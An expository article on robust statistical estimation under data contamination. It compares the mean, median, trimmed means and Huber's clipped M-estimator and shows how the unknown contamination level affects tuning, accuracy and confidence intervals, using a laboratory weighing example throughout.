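# Robust estimation when the contamination level is unknown

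## Contaminated data and what a robust estimator must be told

Robust statistics deals with data that is partly wrong. The wrong part may come from a slipped decimal point, a faulty instrument, a model that fits most cases but not all, or somebody who plants false records. Such data can badly distort an ordinary average, and robust methods limit the damage. Statisticians have worked on these methods since the 1960s, but most of them require the user to supply the fraction of the data that is wrong, or at least an upper bound on it. This fraction is called the contamination level, written ε, and in practice almost nobody knows it. The effect of not knowing ε depends on what the user wants from the data.

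### One hundred weighings

A laboratory weighs a 50-gram object 100 times. Ninety-five readings are sound and follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution centered on 50 grams, with a standard deviation of 1 gram. The other five are all too high by the same amount. The table gives the average error, in grams, of four ways of estimating the weight as that amount grows.

| Estimate | Five readings 10 g too high | 100 g too high | 1,000 g too high |
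|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.5 | 5 | 50 |
| Median | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Trimmed mean, five readings cut from each end | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Trimmed mean, two readings cut from each end | 0.36 | 3.2 | 31 |

Every reading has a weight of 1/100 in the mean, so the error grows in proportion to how far off the bad readings are. The median is the middle of the sorted list. Five bad readings take the top five places whether they are 10 or 1,000 grams too high, so the median moves up two or three places among the sound readings, a shift of 0.07 grams.

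To compute a trimmed mean, the user sorts the readings, drops a fixed share from each end and averages the rest. Cutting five from each end removes all the bad readings, but it also removes the five lightest sound ones, which raises the result by 0.11 grams. Cutting two from each end leaves three bad readings in, and the result is nearly as poor as the plain mean. The results in the two bottom rows differ only because the user chose to cut a different number of readings.

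### Terms for judging an estimator

An estimator is a rule that turns data into a guess at an unknown quantity. Its bias is the difference between its average guess over many repetitions of the experiment and the true value. The table lists biases. Its variance measures how widely the guesses scatter around their average. On 100 clean readings, the mean has a standard deviation of 0.1 grams and the median has a standard deviation of about 0.125 grams.

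Efficiency measures the second kind of loss. It is the variance of the best estimator divided by the variance of the estimator in question, both on clean data. The mean is the best estimator for clean Gaussian data. The median's efficiency there is about 0.64, so a laboratory that uses it on 100 clean readings gets about the precision the mean would give with 64. A trimmed mean that cuts 5% from each end has an efficiency of about 0.97.

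The breakdown point is the largest contaminated fraction at which an estimator's error stays bounded. For the mean it is zero, since one extreme reading can shift it by any amount. For the median it is one half, and for a trimmed mean it is the share cut from each end. This measure is coarse because it only distinguishes bounded error from unbounded error. With 40% of the readings bad and far too high, the median has not broken down, yet it is off by almost a gram. Chen, Gao and Ren (2015), in *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model*, refine the idea with a δ-breakdown point, the smallest contamination level that can move an estimate by more than δ. They prove that an estimator with error of order δ at level ε has a δ-breakdown point of at least ε. A bound on the error at a given ε therefore also implies resistance to outliers, and most recent theory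 uses such bounds.

Mean and median both belong to a family called M-estimators. An M-estimator is the value θ that solves

Σ ψ(xᵢ − θ) = 0,

where the xᵢ are the observations and the function ψ, the score, sets how hard an observation pulls on the estimate from a given distance. The score ψ(u) = u gives the mean. A score of +1 for every observation above θ and −1 for every one below gives the median. Huber's clipped score lies between: it equals u as long as u is between −c and c, and stays at −c or c beyond. The tuning constant c is the point at which an observation's pull stops growing. With c = 1.5, a reading 1,000 grams too high pulls exactly as hard as one 1.5 grams too high, and the five bad weighings shift the estimate by about 0.09 grams. A very large c gives back the mean and a c near zero the median. Huber (1992), in *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, a reprint of the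 1964 paper from which much of the field descends, showed that certain estimators between the mean and the median are the most robust, in a large-sample sense, for contaminated normal data.

### Two models of bad data

Huber's paper also supplied the standard description of such data. In the Huber contamination model each observation comes from the mixture

(1 − ε)P + εQ,

where P is the model, here the Gaussian around the true weight, and Q is any distribution at all. One can picture a biased coin before each weighing: with probability 1 − ε the scale gives a sound reading, and with probability ε it gives a draw from Q. Nothing obliges Q to look strange. It may sit a kilometre away or lie right on top of P.

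The number of bad observations is random in this model. With ε = 0.05 and 100 observations, the average is five, and about 97% of samples contain between one and nine. *Confidence regions and minimax rates in outlier-robust estimation on the probability simplex* (2019) defines a variant that allows at most εn bad observations in a sample of size n, to make the model easier to compare with others.

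Adversarial contamination is harsher. In *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) define it using an adversary who inspects n clean observations, then replaces up to εn of their choice with arbitrary values. Unlike Huber's Q, the adversary sees the sample before acting and can remove good observations as well as add bad ones. In the laboratory, an adversary who replaces the five lightest sound readings with very heavy ones shifts the median by 0.13 grams, about twice as much as five stray heavy readings do.

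*The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023) considers one model of intermediate strength, in which an oblivious adversary must decide which observations to corrupt, and how, before seeing any of them. For most of what follows, the choice of model changes constants more than conclusions. An estimator that withstands an adversary who sees the data also withstands Huber's Q, apart from the random number of corrupted observations, so an error that is unavoidable under Huber's model is also unavoidable under that adversary.

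### The limit on accuracy

How well can anyone do when ε is available? The usual yardstick is the minimax rate, the smallest worst-case error that any procedure can guarantee, up to a constant factor. For the mean of a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 under Huber contamination, the rate is

1/√n + ε.

Chen and colleagues proved a more general form of this result, in which the squared error for a mean with p coordinates is of order p/n or ε², whichever is larger. Setting p = 1 and taking the square root gives the larger of 1/√n and ε, which is within a factor of two of their sum.

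The 1/√n term is ordinary sampling noise, which is present even without contamination and shrinks as the sample grows. Diakonikolas and Kane explain why the ε term does not shrink, using two Gaussians with densities p₁ and p₂ and slightly different means. Each is contaminated only with values that the other produces more often. If the means are the right distance apart, both mixtures have the density (1 − ε)·max(p₁, p₂), so no amount of data can distinguish them.

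At ε = 0.05 the two means can be 0.13 grams apart. An estimate halfway between them is off by 0.066 grams in either case, and any other estimate is further off in one of the two. The median's bias in the table is also 0.066 grams before rounding, so with unlimited data no rule has a better worst case than the median.

The noise and contamination terms are equal when n = 1/ε², which is 400 readings for ε = 0.05. Until then, taking more readings is worthwhile. At 10,000 readings the noise term is down to 0.01 but the contamination term is still 0.05, so the laboratory would gain more from finding its faulty scale than from taking another 10,000 readings. The ratio of the contamination term to the noise term, r = ε√n, is called the contamination radius, and contamination dominates when it exceeds 1. The error still shrinks at the clean-data rate if the number of bad observations is at most of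 order √n, which is about 10 in 100 but only about 1,000 in a million.

The contamination term is as small as ε only because the uncontaminated data are assumed to be Gaussian. If they may instead follow any distribution with variance at most 1, Diakonikolas and Kane put the unavoidable error at order √ε. An adversary can then hide bad observations far out, where a legitimate distribution might also have a tail, and a small amount of mass there moves the mean a long way.

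### Where the assumed level goes in

Users of robust methods rarely know the contamination level ε, so they supply a guess, the assumed level β. Different estimators use β in different places.

In an M-estimator with Huber's clipped score, β sets the clipping point c. The more contamination the user assumes, the lower c should be, and Huber derived a formula relating the two. In a trimmed mean, β is the share cut from each end.

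Data with many coordinates call for something more elaborate. A median taken coordinate by coordinate can be off by ε√d in d dimensions, because small errors in each coordinate add up. The filter, a method from the 2010s, avoids this. It rests on the observation that bad points can move the average far in some direction only if they also inflate the variance in that direction. Suppose the sound data have variance 1 in every direction. The filter then proceeds as follows:

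1. Compute the average of the points and the direction in which they vary most.
2. If the variance in that direction is close enough to 1, stop and report the average.
3. Otherwise delete points that lie far out in that direction, and start again.

The assumed level β has more than one use here. In the version in Kamath's *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2025), "close enough" means an excess variance of at most a constant times β log(1/β). In one of Diakonikolas and Kane's versions, each round can delete only the most extreme points, a share β of the current set. The deletions are random, with farther points more likely to go, and with probability at least 2/3 the filter keeps at least a share 1 − 6β of the sound points to the end. The assumed level therefore also sets the bound on how much good data the method may lose, which is 30% at β = 0.05.

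If β is too high, a trimmed mean discards good readings. On clean data, cutting 25% from each end raises the variance by about a fifth over the plain mean. In a filter, a high β loosens the stopping rule, so the method may stop while bad points still distort the average. If β is too low, the proof behind the method no longer applies. A filter that considers too few points for deletion cannot include all the bad ones, so there is no guarantee that the points it removes are mostly bad. The bottom row of the table shows the same failure in a trimmed mean with β = 0.02 and ε = 0.05.

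Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar (2022), in *Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level*, state the dilemma in general terms. A typical robust algorithm has an error bound f(β) that increases with the assumed contamination level β. If β is at least the true level ε, the error is at most f(β). If β is below ε, the error can be anything. For the filter on Gaussian data, f(β) is proportional to β√log(1/β), so a cautious user who assumes 20% when the truth is 1% gets a guarantee about twelve times looser than necessary. That guarantee is still finite and the user can calculate it in advance, unlike the error from assuming too low a level.

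### Three questions that need separate answers

Much of the theory avoids the dilemma by treating ε as known. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* assumes that the algorithm receives ε. Kamath does the same for simplicity and says in a footnote that the assumption matters little in most cases. Whether that is right depends on which of three things one wants from the estimator.

One question is how accurate an estimate can be if nobody supplies ε. The median gives some reason for hope, since computing it requires no assumed contamination level. An estimator is called adaptive if, without being given ε, it matches the accuracy possible when ε is known, up to a constant factor. Kamath's footnote is about this kind of question, and it includes an exception for the case where the spread of the sound data is also unknown.

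Luo and Gao (2024), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals*, point out that the data cannot in general reveal ε under Huber's model, because Q may be any distribution, including one very close to P. Being unable to learn ε does not by itself rule out a good estimate.

Scientists usually report an estimate with a confidence interval, a range built to contain the true value in, say, 95% of repetitions. With 10,000 weighings, Luo and Gao's bound for the median gives a margin of about 0.16 grams if ε is 0.05 and about 0.035 grams if ε is zero. The median itself is the same in both cases, so a laboratory that doesn't know ε has no obvious way to decide which margin to report.

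## How the contamination level sets the tuning, and what a wrong value costs

Huber's formula gives the best clipping point c for his clipped score at a given contamination level. The same mathematics gives the loss from entering the wrong level. When estimating a single quantity such as a weight, the loss is a few percent over a wide range of wrong guesses. The loss is larger when estimating the spread of the data instead of the center.

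### Huber's formula for the clipping point

To simplify the problem, Huber assumed that the spread of the sound readings is known, here 1 gram, and that the contamination is symmetric, meaning a bad reading is as likely to be too light by a given amount as too heavy by the same amount. Such errors cancel on average, so the estimate is unbiased and only its variance matters.

In large samples, n times the variance of an M-estimator is

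E ψ² / (E ψ′)²,

where ψ′ is the slope of the score. The numerator measures how much the pulls of the individual readings vary. The denominator measures how strongly the total pull responds when the estimate moves. Huber's clipped score has slope 1 between −c and c and slope 0 outside. A bad reading therefore does the most damage beyond the clipping point, where it adds the maximum, c², to the numerator and nothing to the denominator. Let Z be a standard normal variable with density φ, and let Φ(x) be the probability that Z is at most x. With a fraction ε of the readings beyond the clipping point, the worst variance is

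V(c, ε) = [(1 − ε)·E min(Z², c²) + εc²] / [(1 − ε)(2Φ(c) − 1)]².

A small c keeps εc² small but throws away information from sound readings. A large c does the opposite. To find the best compromise, write k = ε/(1 − ε) and minimize

[E min(Z², c²) + kc²] / (2Φ(c) − 1)²,

which differs from V only by a factor that does not depend on c. The expectation equals 2Φ(c) − 1 − 2cφ(c) + 2c²Φ(−c), and its derivative in c is 4cΦ(−c). Setting the derivative of the whole ratio to zero and rearranging gives

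[c(2Φ(−c) + k) − 2φ(c)] · [2Φ(c) − 1 − 2cφ(c)] = 0.

The right-hand bracket is the area under the bell curve between −c and c, less a rectangle that fits beneath it, so it is positive for every c above zero. The left-hand bracket must then be zero, which is Huber's formula:

2φ(c)/c − 2Φ(−c) = ε/(1 − ε).

At this c the worst variance simplifies to 1/[(1 − ε)(2Φ(c) − 1)].

This calculation compares only clipped scores, but Huber proved that no other score has a smaller worst variance either. In his proof, he finds the symmetric contaminated distribution with the least Fisher information, a measure of how much each observation reveals about the unknown quantity. Its density is (1 − ε)φ(x) between −c and c, and falls off exponentially at rate c beyond those points. The condition that its total probability is 1 gives Huber's formula again. The maximum-likelihood estimator for this distribution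 is the M-estimator with the clipped score, so no other score has a smaller variance under it.

The table applies the formula to levels up to 20%. Variances are multiplied by n, so the mean of clean data scores 1.

| Contamination level ε | Best c | Worst variance at that level | Efficiency on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no clipping | 1.00 | 100% |
| 1% | 1.95 | 1.07 | 98.8% |
| 2% | 1.72 | 1.12 | 97.8% |
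| 5% | 1.40 | 1.26 | 95.5% |
| 10% | 1.14 | 1.49 | 92.5% |
| 15% | 0.98 | 1.75 | 90.0% |
| 20% | 0.86 | 2.05 | 87.8% |

The best c moves slowly. Between 5% and 20% the level quadruples, but c falls by less than 40%.

### What a wrong level does to the variance

Suppose the laboratory tunes for an assumed level β that differs from the true ε. Putting the resulting c into V(c, ε) gives the following worst variances.

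| Estimator | Truth: clean | Truth: 5% | Truth: 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (β = 0) | 1.00 | unbounded | unbounded |
| Clipped, β = 1% | 1.01 | 1.30 | 2.58 |
| Clipped, β = 5% | 1.05 | 1.26 | 2.18 |
| Clipped, β = 20% | 1.14 | 1.31 | 2.05 |
| Median | 1.57 | 1.74 | 2.45 |

If a user assumes 5% contamination when the truth is 20%, the worst-case variance is 2.18 instead of 2.05. About 6.5% more readings would make up for this 6.5% increase. Assuming 20% when the truth is 5% raises the worst-case variance by about 4%, and assuming 1% when the truth is 20% raises it by only 26%. The only disastrous choice is to assume no contamination, because then nothing is clipped.

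This estimator is therefore an exception to the general warning of Jain and colleagues that the error can be arbitrarily large when the assumed level is below the true one. The estimate solves Σ ψ(xᵢ − θ) = 0. If a fraction ε of the readings is bad, they contribute at most εc to this sum per reading in the sample, and the sound readings can contribute up to (1 − ε)c in the opposite direction. The second bound is larger whenever ε is below one half, so the estimate stays within a finite distance of the truth for every finite c, and the breakdown point is one half whichever level the user assumed.

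The trimmed mean has no such protection, because a wrong level lowers its breakdown point, whereas in Huber's estimator it lowers the precision. The trimmed mean's error has no limit once the share cut from a tail falls below the share of bad readings there, as happened when the laboratory cut only two from each end. Huber's estimator tuned for 1%, a worse guess than 2%, is off by about 0.11 grams however heavy the five bad readings are. On clean data the two estimators perform almost identically. In large samples, cutting 5% from each end gives the same precision as clipping at c = 1.645, the point that 5% of a normal distribution exceeds.

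### Allowing for bias

Symmetric contamination is an optimistic assumption. The laboratory's five bad readings are all too heavy, so they add bias as well as variance. In *The costs of not knowing the radius*, Rieder, Kohl and Ruckdeschel (2001) calculated how much accuracy is lost by assuming a wrong level, both when contamination is symmetric and when it may fall on one side only. For the second case, they measured the mean squared error, which is the variance plus the square of the bias.

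Huber's approach, which relies on the least informative distribution, is hard to use outside the simple location problem, according to lecture slides from UBC (2015). Rieder and colleagues instead study large samples in which the contamination radius r = ε√n stays fixed. The contamination level ε then shrinks like 1/√n, as does the sampling noise, so both bias and noise still matter as the sample grows.

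The size of the bias follows from a balance of forces. In the worst case all bad readings lie far out on one side and pull with a combined force of εc per reading. When the estimate moves by a small distance t, the sound readings pull back with a force of about (2Φ(c) − 1)t, since only readings within c of the estimate change their pull. The forces balance at t = Aεc, where A = 1/(2Φ(c) − 1). Squaring this bias, multiplying by n and adding the variance gives n times the worst mean squared error:

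A²(E[min(|Z|, c)²] + r²c²).

This is the expression that led to Huber's formula, with r² in place of ε/(1 − ε). The same algebra therefore applies, and the best c solves

r²c = E(|Z| − c)₊ = 2[φ(c) − cΦ(−c)].

The middle term is the average amount by which |Z| exceeds c, counting the excess as zero when |Z| is below c. At the best c, the whole error expression reduces to A.

For 100 readings at ε = 5%, the radius is 0.5 and r² is 0.25. The right-hand side of Huber's formula is 0.25 when ε is 20%, so the best c for the laboratory is 0.86. This is well below the 1.40 listed for 5% in the table of symmetric contamination, because one-sided errors require much harder clipping. If the laboratory uses 1.40, its worst mean squared error is 1.74 instead of 1.64, again a loss of 6.5%.

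The best c now depends on the sample size. With 400 readings and the same faulty scale, r is 1 and the best c drops to 0.44. More data reduce the noise but not the bias, so it is worth giving up some precision to limit the bias.

### The estimator with the smallest relative loss

Rieder and colleagues give a way to choose c when r is unknown. For a given c and radius r, they divide the worst mean squared error by the smallest value achievable at that radius. This ratio is how many times as much data the user needs to match the best achievable accuracy. A ratio of 1.10, for example, is a relative loss of 10%. They then choose the c that minimizes the largest relative loss over all radii in some interval, and call the result the radius-minimax estimator.

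Kohl (2005) supplied the proofs behind this search in *Numerical Contributions to the Asymptotic Theory of Robustness*. The loss of an estimator tuned for one radius grows steadily as the true radius moves away from it in either direction, so the largest loss over an interval must occur at one of the two ends. If one end had the greater loss, the user could reduce it by shifting c slightly, so the best c makes the two losses equal.

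When r may be anything from zero upward, the clipping point c = 0.718, which is optimal for r = 0.62, gives the same loss at r = 0 as when r grows without limit. For this c, 2Φ(c) − 1 is 0.527 and E min(Z², c²) is 0.328. With clean data, n times the variance is therefore 0.328/0.527² = 1.181, a loss of 18.1% against the mean. As r grows without limit, only the squared bias matters. Its coefficient A²c² is 1.854, which is again 1.181 times the smallest possible value, the median's π/2 = 1.571.

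The next table shows how the loss varies in between and compares it with the loss from the median and from the c that Huber's symmetric formula gives for 5% contamination. The second column shows how much damage contamination does even when the user knows r.

| Radius r | Smallest worst mean squared error, times n | Loss with c = 1.398 | Loss with c = 0.718 | Loss with the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
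| 0 | 1.00 | 4.7% | 18.1% | 57.1% |
| 0.2 | 1.16 | 0.1% | 8.5% | 41.2% |
| 0.5 | 1.64 | 6.5% | 0.5% | 20.0% |
| 1 | 2.96 | 29.3% | 2.4% | 6.0% |
| 2 | 7.79 | 56.5% | 10.4% | 0.9% |
| no limit | no limit | 77.3% | 18.1% | 0% |

The median also needs no assumed level, but with clean data it loses 57.1%, about three times the radius-minimax estimator's largest loss of 18.1%. The 18.1% figure also holds for Huber's symmetric problem, because the two error expressions have the same form. Kohl notes that when the radius is completely unknown, a whole family of loss functions, including squared error and average absolute error, leads to the same radius-minimax estimator.

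With 100 readings, a radius of 0.62 means about 6% contamination, so a user who wants to be safe against every level tunes for a fairly small one. High contamination does a lot of damage whatever the tuning, and the relative loss measures only the part that better tuning could have avoided.

The loss is larger for some other quantities. If the center is known and the laboratory wants to estimate the spread, Rieder and colleagues find a largest loss of 50.5% for the radius-minimax estimator and 172.1% for the most robust one, which is based on the median distance of the readings from the center. Readings far from the center carry much more of the information about spread than about location, so clipping them loses more information. For other typical contamination models, Rieder and colleagues report losses below one third. Kohl extended the calculation and found losses of less than 30% for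 binomial and Poisson counts, about 38% for the scale of exponentially distributed lifetimes, and around 50% for the gamma distribution, where two parameters are unknown.

Rough knowledge of the radius r reduces these losses. In most of the models that Rieder and colleagues studied, the loss stays below 12.5% if the user knows r to within a factor of three, which Kohl explains as between one third and three times a central value. The loss is smaller still for location. If the laboratory with 100 readings knows only that ε is between 2% and 18%, clipping at about 0.70 keeps the largest loss near 9%. Kohl reports that Rieder and colleagues concluded that estimating the radius from the data is neither necessary nor worthwhile for users of the radius-minimax estimator. That seems right for location, where knowing r exactly would avoid a loss of at most 18.1%, but the case is weaker for the spread,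 where the loss can reach 50.5%.

### Exact results for sixteen observations

All these percentages come from first-order asymptotics, formulas that become exact only as the sample grows. Kohl checked them by computing exact worst-case errors for n = 16, using normal data with known spread and 5% contamination, so r = 0.2. He calculated the distribution of a sum of clipped readings with a numerical method based on the fast Fourier transform, without simulation. He left out samples in which half or more of the observations were bad, because no estimator can give a useful result for them. Such samples occur less than once in a million here.

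| Estimator | c | Clean data | 5% contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | no clipping | 1.000 | unbounded |
| Tuned for r = 0.2, the true radius | 1.492 | 1.035 | 1.450 |
| Radius-minimax for r from 0.1 to 0.4 | 1.356 | 1.049 | 1.431 |
| Radius-minimax for r from 0 to 2 | 0.824 | 1.145 | 1.443 |
| Radius-minimax for any r | 0.718 | 1.176 | 1.465 |
| Median | limit c = 0 | 1.446 | 1.713 |

The entries are n times the worst mean squared error. Two of the estimators meant for users with vaguer knowledge of the radius beat the one tuned for its true value, because the asymptotic formula sets c too high for a sample this small. Kohl found the exact optimum at c = 1.130, with an error of 1.418. The error of the estimator for a completely unknown radius is only 3.3% above that optimum, and the error of the one tuned for the true radius is 2.3% above it.

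The formula also underestimates the error. For the best estimator at r = 0.2, it gives 1.157, but the exact figure is 1.418. One reason is that first-order theory uses only the average number of bad observations. That average is 0.8 in a sample of 16, but nearly one sample in five has two or more. Because the squared bias grows with the square of the number of bad observations, samples with many of them raise the average error more than samples with few lower it.

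Ruckdeschel and Kohl (2018), in *Computation of Finite Sample Risks of M-Estimators on Neighborhoods*, give the next term of the expansion. Write v² for the variance part of the error, A²·E min(Z², c²), and b for the largest shift one unit of contamination can cause, Ac. The correction to add is

(r/√n)·[v² + b²(1 + 2r²)].

For Kohl's example with c = 1.492 it raises the prediction from 1.157 to 1.370, most of the way to the exact 1.450. A corrected clipping point solves

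r²c·[1 + (r² + 1)/(r² + r√n)] = 2[φ(c) − cΦ(−c)].

The term in square brackets has the same effect as a larger radius. With n = 16 and r = 0.2, the corrected c is about 1.22, which is much closer to the exact optimum of 1.13 than the uncorrected value of 1.49.

Ruckdeschel and Kohl also computed how much a user loses by ignoring the correction. At r = 0.1, using the uncorrected c increases the error by 8.7% with five observations, 4.1% with ten and 0.8% with fifty. For the laboratory's case, 100 readings with r = 0.5, the exact optimum is c = 0.770, and using the uncorrected 0.862 increases the error by only 0.2%. The first-order formula is less accurate in predicting the size of the error, giving 1.64 when the exact minimum is 1.879. The laboratory would therefore be right to trust the formula for choosing c but not for judging how accurate its result is.

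The relative losses appear to shrink when the theory accounts for sample size. Ruckdeschel (2010) repeated the radius-minimax calculation with the second-order correction and found that the largest loss was smaller than the first-order one at every sample size. Kohl saw the same pattern with another criterion, the probability of missing the true value by more than a set margin. For location with a completely unknown radius, the losses stayed well below 40% and were largest in the asymptotic case.

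Assuming a contamination level of zero is risky even when the data look clean. In Kohl's example, with 16 readings and 5% contamination, bad readings about 2.4 standard deviations from the center are enough to make the mean less accurate than the clipped estimators are in their worst case. Such readings hardly stand out, and standard tests of normality missed them more than 90% of the time in his simulations.

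### Kohl's procedure for a roughly known level

Kohl turned these results into a recipe for routine data, where, according to the robustness literature he cites, 1% to 10% of the values are typically wrong. It has four steps:

1. Judge from the quality of the data a lower and an upper bound for ε.
2. Multiply both bounds by √n to get an interval for r, and compute the radius-minimax score for that interval.
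3. Compute a robust starting estimate, such as the median.
4. Correct the starting estimate once, by adding the average of the scores of all observations.

For the laboratory with 100 readings and bounds of 1% and 10%, r lies between 0.1 and 1. The losses at the two ends are equal at c = 0.95, where the largest loss is about 8%. The laboratory takes the median m, clips each difference xᵢ − m at ±0.95, averages the clipped values, multiplies by A = 1.52, and adds the result to m.

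Step 4 makes a single correction instead of solving Σ ψ(xᵢ − θ) = 0 exactly. This is faster and always gives one answer, whereas in some models the equation has several solutions. In 100,000 simulated samples of size 16, Kohl found that the two methods' mean squared errors were within 1% of each other at every clipping point he tried.

The correction also limits how far the final estimate can be from the median. No reading can contribute more than A times c to the average, which is 1.44 grams in the example, so the final estimate stays within that distance of the median. *Infinitesimally Robust Estimation in General* (2009) concludes more generally that the corrected estimate inherits the breakdown point of the starting estimate. A wrong interval in step 1 can therefore make the estimate less accurate, but it cannot make the error unlimited, as it can be with the mean.

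Kohl supplied software for the statistical language R along with the recipe. The function for step 2 takes the two ends of the radius interval as inputs, and the documentation at Quantargo lists zero and infinity as the defaults. If the data are normal with known spread, a user who enters no bounds therefore gets the estimator with c = 0.718.

### When the losses stop being small

The clipping point is measured in standard deviations of the sound readings, and the results above assume this standard deviation is known. If a laboratory believes its scale has a standard deviation of 2 grams but the true value is 1 gram, it will clip at 1.436 grams instead of the intended 0.718. Its largest loss then rises from 18% to about 82%. The laboratory can estimate the standard deviation from the same contaminated readings, but the spread is the harder quantity to protect from contamination, as the 50.5%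 figure shows.

The treatment of ε as shrinking with sample size also matters, because a faulty scale stays faulty however many readings the laboratory takes. If 5% of the readings are bad, r is 0.5 at 100 readings and 5 at 10,000, so tuning that was nearly right for the small sample is far off for the large one. At r = 5, using c = 1.398 makes the mean squared error 73% larger than necessary and the typical error about 32% larger. With c = 0.718, the increases are 16% and about 8%. Clipping close to the median therefore suits a user who expects persistent contamination and has plenty of data.

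At high contamination levels the first-order formula for the bias fails. It assumes that the estimate shifts only a little, so that the opposing pull of the sound readings grows in proportion to the shift. For the median at ε = 40%, the formula gives a worst bias of 0.50 grams, about half the true one. By then the estimate has moved to where sound readings are sparse, so their pull increases less with each further shift.

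## Why the data do not reveal the contamination level

The same distribution of readings can arise at many different contamination levels, so in general we cannot estimate ε from the data, however large the sample. We therefore cannot avoid assuming a wrong level by estimating ε first and then tuning the method to it.

### One distribution, many levels

Clean data from N(0,1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, also fit the description of contaminated data, since

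N(0,1) = 0.95·N(0,1) + 0.05·N(0,1).

The second term is 5% contamination with a Q that happens to equal the model, which Huber's definition permits. Suppose the laboratory takes 5% of its weighings on a scale it believes to be faulty, but the scale works perfectly. No one could tell from the readings which ones came from that scale.

The same step works from any starting level. If the data follow (1 − ε)P + εQ and ε′ is a higher level, they also follow (1 − ε′)P + ε′Q′ with

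Q′ = [εQ + (ε′ − ε)P]/ε′.

Data in which 5% of the readings are 10 grams too high could also be 20% contaminated, with a quarter of the contaminated readings 10 grams too high and the rest distributed like sound readings. Every distribution that is possible at one contamination level is also possible at all higher levels, which is why Luo and Gao call the models nested.

A quantity is identifiable if different values of it always produce different distributions of the data. The contamination level ε is not identifiable, so even an infinite sample, which would reveal the distribution exactly, would not determine ε. *Confidence Intervals for Linear Models with Arbitrary Noise Contamination* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for regression with contaminated noise.

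### The smallest compatible level

We can always describe the same data with a higher contamination level, but describing them with a lower one requires moving part of Q to the sound side, and that part must be distributed exactly like P. There is therefore a smallest level that fits the data. In *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010) propose estimating this level instead of the true one. They study how to find unusual cases, given one sample known to be clean and another that may contain them.

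Let f be the density of all the readings and p the density of the sound ones. The sound part (1 − ε)p can nowhere exceed f, so the smallest compatible level is

1 − inf f(x)/p(x),

where inf denotes the lowest value of the ratio over all x. Suppose the bad 5% come from a scale that is correctly centered on 50 grams but has a standard deviation of 2 grams instead of 1. The ratio is lowest at exactly 50 grams, where the bad readings are half as dense as sound ones. It equals 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.975 there, so the smallest compatible level is 2.5%. Half of the contamination passes for sound data.

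A finite sample gives a lower confidence bound on ε. Pick any region of possible readings, and let F be the share of all readings that fall in it and P₀ the share of sound ones. Even if every bad reading falls in the region, F is at most (1 − ε)P₀ + ε, which means that

ε ≥ (F − P₀)/(1 − P₀).

In the laboratory's 100 weighings, five readings lie above 53 grams, where only 0.13% of sound readings would fall. With 95% confidence, the long-run share above 53 grams is at least 2.0%, so ε is at least about 1.9%. This calculation assumes the laboratory knows the true weight and chose the 53-gram limit before looking at the readings. Blanchard and colleagues search many regions at once and make a larger allowance for chance. They prove that their bound approaches the smallest compatible level as both samples grow, for any distributions.

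Blanchard and colleagues prove that, unless the data can take only finitely many values, no upper confidence bound on ε can be valid for all distributions and ever usefully below 100%. This holds even if Q is not allowed to contain any share of P, because Q may still be arbitrarily hard to tell from P. For the same reason, no estimator of the level has a worst-case error that shrinks as the sample grows. An estimator can converge to the smallest compatible level for each pair of distributions, but nobody can say in advance how large a sample it will need.

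The problem is slightly worse when the center is unknown. Suppose the sound readings follow N(50,1) and the bad 5% follow N(52,1). If the center is known to be 50 grams, the smallest contamination level that fits the data is the true 5%. But the same data also fit a center of 50.015 grams with only 4.3% contamination. A laboratory that looks for the lowest level over all possible centers would choose a level that is too low and a weight that is slightly wrong.

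### Harmless contamination and the stated error

An estimator's error depends on how the readings are distributed, not on whether we call them clean or contaminated. If Q equals P, the median of 100 readings is as accurate as it is on clean data, whether the user believes ε is 5% or zero. In regression, according to *Confidence Intervals for Linear Models with Arbitrary Noise Contamination*, an M-estimator can converge to the right coefficients even with ε close to 1, as long as the noise is independent of the explanatory variables.

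A user who reports an error must allow for every Q consistent with the data, including those in which all the bad readings are too heavy. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (2026) notes that an error bound that depends on the unknown ε is not yet a valid confidence set. The nesting makes this harder, because an interval that is valid at all levels up to some maximum must be valid at that maximum even when the data are clean.

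According to *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination* (2025), the large-sample distribution of an M-estimator depends on both ε and Q, so valid inference requires a model of the contamination, but users commonly apply the formulas for clean normal data anyway. The usual clipping point of 1.345 gives 95% efficiency on clean data and, by Huber's formula, is the best choice for a contamination level of about 5.8%. A user who combines this clipping point with the clean-data formulas therefore allows for nearly 6% contamination when computing the estimate but none when computing its standard error.

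### Testing for contamination first

Many analysts make a simpler version of the same attempt by testing the data for normality or looking for outliers, then using the mean if they find no problem. Kohl simulated a case in which this fails. He drew 100,000 samples of 16 observations from a standard normal distribution and replaced each observation, with probability 5%, by a value between 2.45 and 2.46. These values lie just beyond about 2.4 standard deviations, the distance at which the mean loses its advantage.

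He then ran four standard normality tests at the 5% significance level. They did little better than rejecting 5% of the samples at random, which would have missed the contamination in 95% of them. The Anderson–Darling test missed it in 93.3% of the samples, the Shapiro–Wilk test in 93.4%, the Cramér–von Mises test in 93.7% and the Lilliefors version of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test in 94.2%.

Part of this failure is unavoidable, because about 44% of such samples contain no bad observation. If the tests rejected 5% of those, as they should, they rejected only 6% to 8% of the samples with at least one bad observation. Looking for outliers would not have helped either. An analyst who flags everything beyond 2.5 standard deviations would flag 1.24% of observations in clean data and 1.18% in contaminated data, because the bad values lie just inside the limit.

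Kohl computed each clipped estimator both by solving its equation exactly and by correcting the median once. The mean squared errors from the same samples, multiplied by 16, were as follows.

| Estimator | Exact solution | One correction |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.480 | – |
| Tuned for the true radius, 0.2 | 1.445 | 1.434 |
| Radius-minimax for r from 0.1 to 0.4 | 1.428 | 1.423 |
| Radius-minimax for r from 0 to 2 | 1.441 | 1.448 |
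| Radius-minimax for any r | 1.462 | 1.468 |
| Median | 1.712 | – |

All the clipped estimators beat the mean, but only by 1% to 4%, and the margin for the most cautious one was about as large as the simulation error. The median did much worse than the mean, so these samples don't support using the most robust estimator available.

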